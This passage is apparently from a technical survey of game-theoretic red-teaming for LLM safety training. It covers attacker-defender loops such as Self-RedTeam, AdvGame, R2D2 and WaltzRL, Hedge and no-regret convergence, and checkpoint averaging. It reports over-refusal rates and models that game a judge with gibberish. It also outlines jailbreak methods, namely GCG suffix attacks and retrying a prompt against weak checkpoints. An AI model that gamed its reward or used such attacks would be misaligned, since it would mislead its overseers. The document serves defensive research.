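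*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a training loop with a term of this kind. The attacker earns a reward when a judge counts its attack as a success. The defender learns to prefer a short refusal over each harmful answer that an attack obtained, and to keep answering a set of harmless requests. The harmless requests don't affect the attacker's reward, so the two objectives are not exact opposites. This mismatch causes no problem, because the attacker has no influence over those requests either.

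Self-RedTeam is, strictly speaking, a general-sum game because of the defender's format reward and KL penalty. Both depend on the defender's answers to prompts that the attacker chose. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain from prompts that make the defender break the format or stray from its reference model, but in Self-RedTeam it doesn't. The attacker's own format reward, its reward for preserving the seed's intent and its KL penalty depend only on its prompts, so by themselves they would leave the equilibria of a zero-sum game in place.

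Liu and colleagues treat the format and intent rewards as limits on the players' strategies, but their argument doesn't cover the KL penalty. Extending it would be hard because it relies on very large penalties, and a model under a very large KL penalty would remain the reference model. The departure from a zero-sum game is probably small in practice. With their coefficient of 0.01, the defender's penalty for an answer 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model is only 0.1.

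### Winning with gibberish

In AdvGame, as in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a seed request that is either harmful or harmless. A judge then compares two of the defender's answers. If the seed is harmless, the judge picks the answer that complies more fully. If the seed is harmful, it picks the better deflection, which is an answer that engages with the user and offers safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. The judge's instructions for harmful seeds include a scale from 0 to 10, on which a good deflection gets 8 or more, a flat refusal gets 3 to 5, and direct compliance or unreadable text gets 0 to 2.

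A zero-sum attacker would receive the negative of the defender's score. Paulus and colleagues object that gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer, so an attacker that provokes gibberish wins regardless of the seed, which makes its task too easy. The attacker then has little incentive to elicit harmful compliance, and a defender that never faces serious attempts to elicit it won't learn to resist them.

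Their alternative swaps the two goals. On harmful seeds the attacker wants compliance, and on harmless seeds it wants deflection. Take a request for a phishing e-mail and a question about how to kill a Linux process, which sounds violent but only means stopping a program. With invented scores, the two rules pay as follows:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
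|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing e-mail | Full answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| | Refusal | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| | Deflection | 9 | −9 | 2 |
| | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linux process | Full answer | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| | Deflection | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the phishing request, the zero-sum attacker does equally well with a finished phishing e-mail and with gibberish. On the Linux question, gibberish is its best outcome. The AdvGame attacker gets nothing for gibberish in either case, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. (On harmless requests it earns more from an evasive answer than from a flat refusal, so over-refusal in the usual sense is not quite what it is looking for.)

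The objection depends on the judge, and it doesn't seem to apply to Self-RedTeam. Its judge, WildGuard, would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. If $a$ is the reward for safety and $b$ the reward for refusing or complying correctly, a gibberish reply to a harmful prompt would give the attacker $b-a$, compared with $a+b$ for a harmful reply. A gibberish reply to a harmless prompt would give the attacker $-a-b$, its worst result. It is the defender that has an incentive to produce gibberish, since it would get the maximum reward for answering a harmless prompt that way. Liu and colleagues train the model on ordinary conversations at the same time, to preserve the quality of its answers.

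A defender at equilibrium would avoid gibberish, because gibberish scores badly for the defender too, so training should gradually close off the attacker's easy win. Paulus and colleagues claim that training won't get close to that equilibrium in practice. How easily a zero-sum attacker would find gibberish is an empirical question, and they report no experiment that changes only the payoff rule.

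If the defender has one best answer to every prompt, the attacker's payoff affects which prompts the defender trains on, but not what the ideal defender would do. Wen and colleagues give the two players separate reward functions, and their safety proof doesn't assume that the rewards are opposites. On this view, the attacker's payoff directs a search for failures, and developers can choose whichever payoff finds the most useful ones.

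### An earlier argument from image classifiers

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, had already found a related fault in the training of image classifiers. A classifier's error on a picture is either 0 or 1. Most small changes to the picture or the weights leave the error unchanged, and a few make it jump, so its gradient cannot guide a search. Trainers therefore replace the error with a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label. In Mądry's formula, the attacker raises this loss and the trainer lowers it.

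Replacing the error with the loss works for the trainer but not for the attacker. Up to a constant factor, the loss is an upper bound on the error, so a very small loss implies a very small error. But the attacker can raise the loss without raising the error.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with an example that can be worked through with numbers. Suppose there are 100 labels. One change to a picture gives the right label a probability of 0.011, one wrong label 0.009 and the other 98 labels 0.010 each. The classifier still chooses the right label, but the loss is $-\ln 0.011\approx 4.5$. Another change gives the right label 0.499 and one wrong label 0.501. Now the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attacker that maximizes the loss will choose the first change and fail. Training on such failed attacks doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness.

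Their remedy is to give the attacker its own objective, the margin by which the best wrong label beats the right one:

$$\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $f_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$, and $y$ is the correct label. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake, so an attacker that finds its maximum will find a mistake whenever one exists. The trainer still minimizes the cross-entropy, so the two players now optimize different quantities, although the contest over the error rate is still zero-sum, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge.

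How much of this applies to refusal depends on how the attacker searches. GCG, the suffix search, has the same problem as the image attacks. Because a judge's verdict is 0 or 1, GCG instead maximizes a surrogate, the probability of a chosen target text. The usual target is only an agreeable opening, and a model can produce that opening and then refuse. A complete harmful answer would be a sound target, because a model's chance of giving some harmful answer is at least its chance of giving that one.

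R2D2, the training loop built around GCG, has one defender loss that fits the prescription and one that doesn't. The toward loss rewards a fixed refusal. If that refusal is the whole answer, then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer}\mid x)\;\le\;1-f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;\le\;-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x),$$

so lowering the loss lowers a ceiling on the chance of harm. The away loss only makes one target text less probable, and the model could still give the same harmful information in other words. The away loss is also the one that directly opposes GCG's objective, so the zero-sum part of R2D2's training is the part without a guarantee.

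Attackers trained by reinforcement learning learn from the scores of sampled answers, so they don't need a smooth loss. The argument about gradients therefore doesn't apply to Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. But an attacker that maximizes the defender's loss will still find whatever makes that loss large, which may be gibberish rather than a harmful answer.

### What the zero-sum condition provides

The argument for keeping the game zero-sum is that it provides guarantees that general-sum games lack. In the toy game with two attacks and two hardened models, the even mix of models keeps the attack success rate at or below 0.4 against any attacker, including one with goals the developers did not anticipate. An equilibrium of a general-sum game only shows how well the defender does against an attacker with the payoffs the developers assumed.

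A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which of them each player has learned. Let $S(\mu,\pi)$ be the attack success rate, and suppose that $(\mu_1,\pi_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\pi_2)$ are both equilibria. Then

$$S(\mu_1,\pi_1)\le S(\mu_1,\pi_2)\le S(\mu_2,\pi_2)\le S(\mu_2,\pi_1)\le S(\mu_1,\pi_1).$$

The first and third steps hold because the defender cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the other two hold because the attacker cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same rate, so all the rates are equal, and $\mu_1$ paired with $\pi_2$ is an equilibrium too. Being able to pair strategies this way matters in deployment, where the defender faces attackers it never trained with. In a general-sum game, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, as when a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right.

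Even a harmless-looking penalty changes what the guarantee covers. Suppose that training subtracts 0.6 from the toy attacker's payoff when it uses suffixes, much as a KL penalty would. The payoff from suffixes is then −0.5 against the suffix-hardened model and 0.1 against the rewording-hardened one, while the payoff from rewording is still 0.6 and 0.2. Rewording is always better, so the attacker uses only rewording, and the developers choose the rewording-hardened model. The attack success rate in training is 0.2, which looks better than the original 0.4, but an outside attacker who faces no penalty can use suffixes and succeed at a rate of 0.7.

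With a penalty on attacks, the game still has the equilibria of a zero-sum game, but its guarantee applies to the success rate minus the penalty. If the guarantee limits that difference to 0.2, an attack with a penalty of $c$ can succeed at a rate of up to $0.2+c$. Paulus and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. Their KL penalty confines the game to readable text, and they suggest handling unreadable suffixes with filters that flag improbable strings.

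### What remains without it

General-sum games still have Nash equilibria, but learning may not lead to them. The best-known general result concerns regret, which is how much better a player would have done over all rounds with the best single fixed strategy. If each player's average regret per round shrinks to zero, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over pairs of strategies such that neither player would gain by ignoring it and committing to one strategy in advance. For the attacker, the condition is

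$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mu,\pi)\sim\sigma}\big[u_A(\mu,\pi)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(\mu,\pi)\sim\sigma}\big[u_A(\mu',\pi)\big]\quad\text{for every fixed }\mu',$$

and the defender's condition has the same form. If $\sigma$ is the record of past rounds, the two conditions together mean that neither player has any regret.

In a correlated equilibrium the two players' choices may be linked, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to randomize independently. The link can make a defender look safer than it is. Suppose the developers in the toy example count every harmful answer, at the rates in the original table, but the attacker earns a reward only for unusually detailed ones, which either attack obtains from either model 5% of the time. Training alternates between rounds of suffixes against the suffix-hardened model and rounds of rewording against the rewording-hardened one. The average success rate,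 by the developers' count, is 0.15. The attacker has no regret, because it earns 0.05 whatever it does. The developers have none either, because always using the suffix-hardened model would have given a rate of 0.35 and always using the other would have given 0.45.

The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the 0.15 attack success rate depends on the two sides' choices staying correlated. If the developers deploy an even mix of the two models, either attack succeeds at a rate of 0.4. The players' average strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium either, because the suffix-hardened model alone would do better than the mix of models against an even mix of attacks. With zero-sum payoffs, this record would not have lasted, because the attacker would have noticed that it could raise its success rate from 0.15 to 0.4 by using suffixes in every round.

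Paulus and colleagues obtain a unique Nash equilibrium for AdvGame without the zero-sum condition, by relying on the KL penalty. If the defender could set its answer to each prompt separately, its best strategy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{def}}(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The attacker then has a unique best response to this defender. The equilibrium makes unsafe answers rare without ruling them out. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, if the judge prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in 62% of comparisons, the odds of the unsafe answer against the safe one fall by a factor of about 130.

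The derivation also lets the defender's best answer depend on the original seed and on whether that seed was harmful. Paulus and colleagues note that the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt, so it has to infer both. If a harmful and a harmless seed can lead to the same prompt, the defender's best answer again depends on the attacker's strategy, and the argument for a unique equilibrium no longer holds.

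### Cooperation inside the defender

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, abandon the contest altogether and describe safety training as a positive-sum game, in which both players can gain at once. Their method, WaltzRL, trains two language models. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent reads the answer and, if it finds the answer unsafe or needlessly cautious, suggests how to revise it. The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The core of the feedback agent's reward is the change in that score:

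$$R_{\text{improve}}=R_c(\text{revised answer})-R_c(\text{first answer})$$

The feedback agent earns 1 when its feedback turns an unsafe answer into a good one and loses 1 when its feedback spoils a good answer. It receives this reward only if it also labeled the first answer correctly.

Zhang and colleagues claim that cooperation reduces harmful answers and over-refusal together, whereas a filter that blocks unsafe answers reduces the first at the expense of the second. They tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaging over three sets of attack prompts and two sets of harmless ones:

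| | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained on the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained on the same reward, with a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The results support the claim, although most of the drop in over-refusal also occurs when one model trains alone on the conversation agent's reward. The second agent mainly improves safety.

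WaltzRL doesn't settle whether the game between attacker and defender is zero-sum, because the attacker isn't one of its players. Its players are two cooperating models that together make up the defender, and the attack prompts come from a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues deploy both models and argue that an attack must get past both to succeed. Their tests use prompts written without knowledge of the feedback agent, so the tests don't show how the two models would fare against an attacker trained against them.

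## No-regret learning and what converges on average

An equilibrium is only useful to developers if training can find one. In the toy game, players who always switch to the best response to the last move keep cycling through the same moves. If players change their strategies more gradually, the average of their strategies over all rounds converges to the equilibrium, though the strategies themselves may keep cycling, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*. The usual proof that the averages converge uses the notion of regret.

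### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Suppose that the developers have $n$ models and send each request to one of them at random. In round $t$ they use the probabilities $\pi_t$, the attacker uses the mixed strategy $\mu_t$, and the attack success rate is $S(\mu_t,\pi_t)$. The defender's regret after $T$ rounds is the total success rate it allowed, minus the total that the best single model would have allowed against the same attacks:

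$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\mu_t,\pi_t)-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\mu_t,i)$$

The attacker's regret is the total that its best single attack would have achieved, minus the total it did achieve:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_A(T)=\max_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(j,\pi_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\mu_t,\pi_t)$$

A learning method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, against any opponent.

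The obvious method is to follow the leader, which means using whichever model has the best record so far. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, show how badly this can go. In their example, two options take turns at losing, timed so that the current leader always loses next. After the first round the follower loses every time, while either option alone would have lost only half the time. The regret is therefore about $T/2$, and the average never shrinks. (When both players follow the leader, the procedure is called fictitious play. Its averages do converge in zero-sum games, as Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimism Without Regularization*, although it is not a no-regret method.)

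Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, shifts probability toward the leader without jumping to it. After each round it multiplies the probability of every model by a factor that depends on how that model would have done, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)=\frac{\pi_t(i)\,e^{-\eta S(\mu_t,i)}}{\sum_{k}\pi_t(k)\,e^{-\eta S(\mu_t,k)}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. An attacker running Hedge uses the same formula with a plus sign in the exponents.

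The proof that Hedge has no regret takes only a few lines. Start every model with a weight of 1, and let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best one. That model ends with a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the total weight at the end is at least this large. The total starts at $n$, and in a round where Hedge's own expected loss is $h_t$, it falls to at most $e^{-\eta h_t+\eta^2/8}$ times what it was. (This step uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.) Writing $H$ for the sum of the $h_t$, we get

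$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le n\,e^{-\eta H+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H-L^*\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to shift weight to the good models, and a large one makes the second term large because Hedge shifts weight too much after each round. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$ minimizes the sum of the two terms. The regret is then at most $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$, and the average regret per round is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses its attacks.

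### From low regret to equilibrium

Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar\mu$ be the averages of the two players' strategies over all $T$ rounds. A fixed attack succeeds against $\bar\pi$ at exactly its average success rate over the rounds, because sending a request to a mixture of models gives the mixture of their success rates. The definitions of regret then become

$$\max_j S(j,\bar\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\mu_t,\pi_t)+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_A(T)}{T},$$

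$$\min_i S(\bar\mu,i)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(\mu_t,\pi_t)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_D(T)}{T}.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\max_j S(j,\bar\pi)-\min_i S(\bar\mu,i)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_A(T)+\mathrm{Reg}_D(T)}{T}.$$

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the left. Therefore, no attack can score above the value by more than the difference between these terms against the average defender, and no defender can hold the average attacker below the value by more than that difference. If both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

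Because the game is zero-sum, both players' regrets contain the same success rate, which cancels in the subtraction. In a general-sum game, the two lines would contain different payoffs, and low regret would guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Freund and Schapire gave an early version of this argument in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), with one player running Hedge and the other always responding perfectly. They also used it to give a short proof of von Neumann's theorem that the order of moves doesn't matter, since Hedge can make the gap as small as one likes. Their paper *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) is the usual reference for the result.

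### Five rounds of the toy game

The toy game is small enough to follow by hand. Let the developers run Hedge with a learning rate of 1, starting from an even mix of the two models. Let the attacker see the current mix, though not the model that a particular request will reach, and choose the better attack. In the first round both attacks are equally good, and the attacker picks suffixes. The suffix-hardened model would have allowed 0.1 and the other 0.7, so Hedge multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ and $e^{-0.7}\approx0.50$. After rescaling, the suffix-hardened model gets 65% of requests. The next rounds go as follows:

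| Round | Share of suffix-hardened model | Attacker's choice | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Suffixes | 0.40 |
| 2 | 65% | Rewording | 0.46 |
| 3 | 55% | Rewording | 0.42 |
| 4 | 45% | Suffixes | 0.43 |
| 5 | 60% | Rewording | 0.44 |

After the fifth round the mix is exactly even again, and the sequence repeats forever. The attacker never settles on one strategy, but it uses suffixes in two out of every five rounds, which is the 40% that the equilibrium requires.

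The defender's average is slightly off. The suffix-hardened model gets 55% of requests instead of 50%, and an attacker who exploited this could succeed at a rate of 0.42, which is 0.02 above the game's value of 0.40. The average success rate in the table is 0.43, and either model alone would have allowed 0.40, so the defender's average regret is 0.03. The attacker's is −0.01, because the best fixed attack against these five mixes would have reached only 0.42. It can't be positive, since the attacker responds perfectly in every round. The two regrets add up to the 0.02 gap.

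A learning rate of 0.1 produces the same five attacks and cuts the gap from 0.02 to 0.002. This comparison slightly favors small learning rates because the defender starts with the even mix, which is already its equilibrium strategy. From a worse start, a lower rate would take longer to reach that strategy.

### How many rounds it takes

With a perfectly responding attacker, the gap is at most the defender's average regret. To bring the bound $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$ down to $\varepsilon$, the developers need

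$$T=\frac{\ln n}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. For 1,000 strategies and a gap of 0.01, or one percentage point of attack success, that is about 35,000 rounds. R2D2, the training loop built around suffix search, stops after 500. Hedge run for 500 rounds on 1,000 strategies would guarantee a gap of about 0.08.

The number of rounds needed to reach a given gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, $n$. If the attacker runs Hedge over all suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the defender responds perfectly, there are about $10^{90}$ strategies, but $\ln n$ is only about 207, so a gap of 0.01 takes about a million rounds. However, Hedge keeps a weight for every suffix, and $10^{90}$ weights are far too many to store.

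Some enormous games avoid this because each part of a strategy adds separately to the payoff. A suffix's success depends on the whole string, so the attacker can't just keep 20 lists of 32,000 weights, one list for each position, and multiply the weights of the chosen tokens. Even if that shortcut worked, it wouldn't reduce the number of rounds. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) proves that, for strategies that combine a fixed number of parts, Hedge's worst-case regret grows with the square root of $\ln n$, whatever the learning rate. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that, more generally, no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T\ln n}$ rate against an arbitrary opponent.

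Two players can reach a small gap in far fewer rounds if both learn predictably. In optimistic Hedge, each player counts the most recent round twice, as a forecast of the next one. With the constants given by Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, two players with 1,000 strategies each reach a gap of 0.01 in about 1,400 rounds, compared with about 138,000 for ordinary Hedge. With 1,000 models against $10^{90}$ suffixes, they reach the same gap in about 21,000 rounds. Tsuchiya shows that this drops to about 7,700 if each player knows how many strategies the other has and sets its learning rate accordingly.

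### Which premises survive fine-tuning

These guarantees assume that the game stays the same every round, that success rates are linear in the strategies, that players learn how all their strategies would have done, and that they carry out every update exactly. Developers can choose to keep the game fixed, and whether success rates are linear depends on what counts as a strategy. Fine-tuning violates the last two assumptions.

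Keeping the game fixed means freezing the judge and the set of harmful requests. If the developers replace the judge halfway through, Hedge still has low regret, since its bound holds for any sequence of losses. But the average strategies then combine play from two different games and may be far from the equilibrium of either. A frozen judge can also cause problems if the model changes too much for the judge to score it accurately. *RSPO* (2025), which describes a self-play method for training language models, warns that a model can drift far from its reference model over many rounds, while the model that scores its answers may be accurate only near the reference. In that case, the averages approach the equilibrium of a game with inaccurate payoffs.

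Success rates are linear in the probabilities of a mixed strategy and in the probabilities that a single model assigns to whole answers, but not in the model's weights, which fine-tuning adjusts. A KL penalty isn't linear in the answer probabilities, but the proof still holds because the penalty on an average of distributions is never more than the average of their penalties. The equality in the proof becomes an inequality in the direction the proof needs.

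Full feedback is much harder to get. Hedge needs the loss of every strategy in every round, including those nobody played, but fine-tuning scores only the answers the model produced. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) analyze variants of optimistic Hedge under both kinds of feedback. With full feedback, their bound on the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. When players see only the result of the move they made, the bound grows with the fifth root of that number and shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of rounds. For $10^{90}$ suffixes, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would then take roughly $10^{100}$ rounds. Real attackers don't need to test suffixes one at a time, because a suffix that nearly works is a clue to others that might. The theorem doesn't use such clues, so it doesn't show how much they help.

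In principle, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty comes close to making exact updates. As in AdvGame, the best new model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $R$ is now the expected reward against the current opponent and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is the previous round's model, this is Hedge with a learning rate of $1/\beta$, applied to the possible answers to each prompt. If the reference model stays fixed throughout training, as it often does, the formula doesn't use rewards from earlier rounds, and the result is a softened best response to the latest opponent.

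The learning rate would also have to be very low. To guarantee a gap of 0.01 in the smallest number of rounds, $\eta$ must be 0.04, so $\beta$ must be 25 for rewards between 0 and 1. One round can then change the odds between two answers by at most about 4%. With $\beta=0.1$, the second term of Hedge's bound is already 1.25 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing, since the loss can't exceed 1.

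In return, Hedge can start from a trained model instead of a uniform distribution, which replaces $\ln n$ with the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the best answer. For a single prompt, starting from a uniform distribution over all 512-token answers would require about 27 million rounds. If the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time, about 23,000 rounds are enough.

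Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, built a training method on this update. Their game is about preferences rather than attacks: two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and each tries to give the answer that a judge prefers. Each round, they sample several answers to a prompt and estimate how often each one beats the others. They then train the model so that

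$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\approx\eta\Big(\text{estimated win rate of }y-\tfrac12\Big).$$

An answer becomes more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. The approximation has errors because the win rates come from a few samples, the ½ replaces a normalizing term that takes a lot of compute to calculate, and the training only partly fits the target.

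Wu and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, assuming that the network can represent each updated distribution exactly. The result applies to the mixture of all the models from round 1 to round $T$. The algorithm they run keeps only the latest weights and never forms that mixture, so the theorem does not cover the model it produces.

### Robust training with an oracle

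One way to relax these premises is to run Hedge only on the side with a short list of strategies. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that tries to minimize the largest of $m$ loss functions. For a language model, these could be the success rates of $m$ known attack methods. The adversary runs Hedge over the $m$ losses, putting more weight on those on which the learner has done badly. The learner then trains a new model on the current weighted mixture, and the process repeats.

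The training procedure serves as an "oracle". It doesn't have to find the best model for the mixture, only one whose loss is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible. After $T$ rounds, Chen and colleagues draw one of the $T$ models at random and prove that its expected loss satisfies

$$\max_{i\le m}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_i\big]\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}},$$

where $\tau$ is the worst-case loss of the best single model. The proof needs no assumption about how the loss depends on the weights, and it never enumerates the learner's strategies. It replaces exact updates with an assumption about the quality of training, which developers can test on a given mixture only if they have some idea of the best achievable loss.

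But each round is a whole training run, so with 20 attack methods, bringing the last term down to 0.1 takes about 600 runs. The guarantee also covers only the methods on the list, and the mixture has not been trained against any new method an attacker might use.

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits with sets of four image corruptions, such as altered backgrounds. The scheme clearly beat training on a fixed, even mixture of the corruptions, so the adversary's reweighting helped. With 50 networks, the average loss of the individual networks on the worst corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31, depending on the set. Averaging the networks' predictions reduced the loss to between 0.19 and 0.34.

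Averaging predictions helps because their loss function, cross-entropy, is convex in the prediction, so the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss. For an attack success rate, which is linear in the answer probabilities, the two would be equal. Chen and colleagues also prove that some form of mixing is unavoidable in general, because finding a single solution that does nearly as well as the mixture is NP-hard even with a perfect oracle, which means that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

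### What the average of a training run could mean

Developers who wanted the theorem's guarantee would have to deploy the average strategy, and for a language model "average" has at least three meanings.

The most literal approach is to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from every round and draw one at random for each request. This gives exactly the mixture $\bar\pi$. The same checkpoint has to answer every turn of a conversation, since switching midway would create a defender that never took part in training.

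The guarantee limits the success rate per request, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. Suppose a prompt works on the first 50 of 1,000 checkpoints and on none of the later ones. It succeeds against the mixture 5% of the time, so an attacker who sends it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The final checkpoint alone would refuse it every time, but the mixture gives the weak models from early in training as much weight as the strong ones. The theorem permits this because the early models' share of the total shrinks as training goes on.

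A second possibility is to average the output distributions:

$$\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

For a single request, averaging the checkpoints' answer probabilities gives every answer the same probability as drawing a checkpoint at random, so the theorem applies to both. Developers could approximate this average by distillation, training one new model on answers sampled from randomly chosen checkpoints. The new model replaces the whole collection, but it matches the average only as well as it has learned to imitate it, and it may not match it on attack prompts unlike those used for distillation.

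The average has to be over whole answers, not over the next token. Suppose that, given a harmful request, one checkpoint opens agreeably and then refuses, while another refuses at once but would comply if its answer began with an agreeable opening. Neither gives a harmful answer on its own, but a program that averages their next-token probabilities at each step will sometimes take the opening from the first and the continuation from the second. The true mixture avoids this because the second checkpoint almost certainly didn't produce the agreeable opening, so it should get almost no weight in the rest of the answer.

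The third meaning, averaging the weights, takes the fewest resources because it needs only one extra copy of the model, but it isn't the average the theorem describes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a moving average of past weights as a training opponent. It notes that this opponent need not be the mixture of the past models, because a model's outputs are not linear in its weights.

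Averaging the weights of checkpoints can produce a model that behaves very differently from a mixture of them. Suppose a model has two weights and refuses a harmful request with probability $1/(1+e^{-w_1w_2})$. A checkpoint with both weights at 3 refuses 99.99% of the time, and so does one with both weights at −3, since the product is 9 in both cases. A mixture of the two therefore also refuses 99.99% of the time. Averaging their weights gives a model with both weights at 0, which refuses only half the time.

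Checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run usually lie much closer together than this. If the weights change only slightly, the outputs change almost linearly with them, so averaging the weights has much the same effect as averaging the outputs. Weight averaging can therefore be expected to work in some runs, but experiments are needed to find out how often. The usual moving average also counts recent rounds more heavily, whereas the theorem counts all rounds equally. If each round keeps 99% of the old average, the result mostly reflects the last hundred rounds or so. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such an average for a different purpose, as a slowly moving target that keeps each update small.

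## Last-iterate convergence and cycling

Developers normally deploy the model from the final round of training, but the guarantee from no-regret learning covers only the mixture of the models from every round. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. Developers would therefore prefer last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies themselves approach an equilibrium as training continues.

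### Gradient steps in the game xy

Last-iterate convergence can fail in a game where one player chooses a number $x$ to minimize the product $xy$ and the other chooses a number $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because neither player can change the product while the other stays at zero.

The toy game with two models and two attacks is the same game after a change of variables. Let $x$ be the share of requests that go to the rewording-hardened model, minus 0.5, and let $y$ be the share of attacks that use suffixes, minus 0.4. Multiplying out the table of success rates gives an attack success rate of exactly $0.4+xy$.

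Suppose that both players take small steps of size $\eta$ in whatever direction improves their own result:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them shows that each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$, the squared distance from the equilibrium, by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. It grows because each step is tangent to the circle around the equilibrium that passes through the current point $(x,y)$, so the step ends outside that circle. Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. With $\eta=0.01$, the same growth takes 10,000 steps.

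The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, fixes this by looking ahead. Each player works out where both players would be after an ordinary step, then returns to the starting point and moves in the direction that would be best from there:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(y_t+\eta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(x_t-\eta y_t)$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 for $\eta=0.1$. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 of its initial value.

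Looking ahead takes two gradient computations per step. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it uses the previous gradient to forecast the next:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1})$$

Many training loops update the two players in turn rather than simultaneously, so that each responds to the other's latest move. In this game, taking turns stops the outward spiral, but the players still circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

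| Method, with steps of size 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | About 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.61 |

### Learners that return to where they started

The trouble also arises with methods other than gradient steps. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a large family of no-regret methods called "follow the regularized leader" in continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps. Each player chooses the strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty (the regularizer), which stops the player from jumping straight to the current leader. Hedge belongs to this family and uses a penalty based on entropy.

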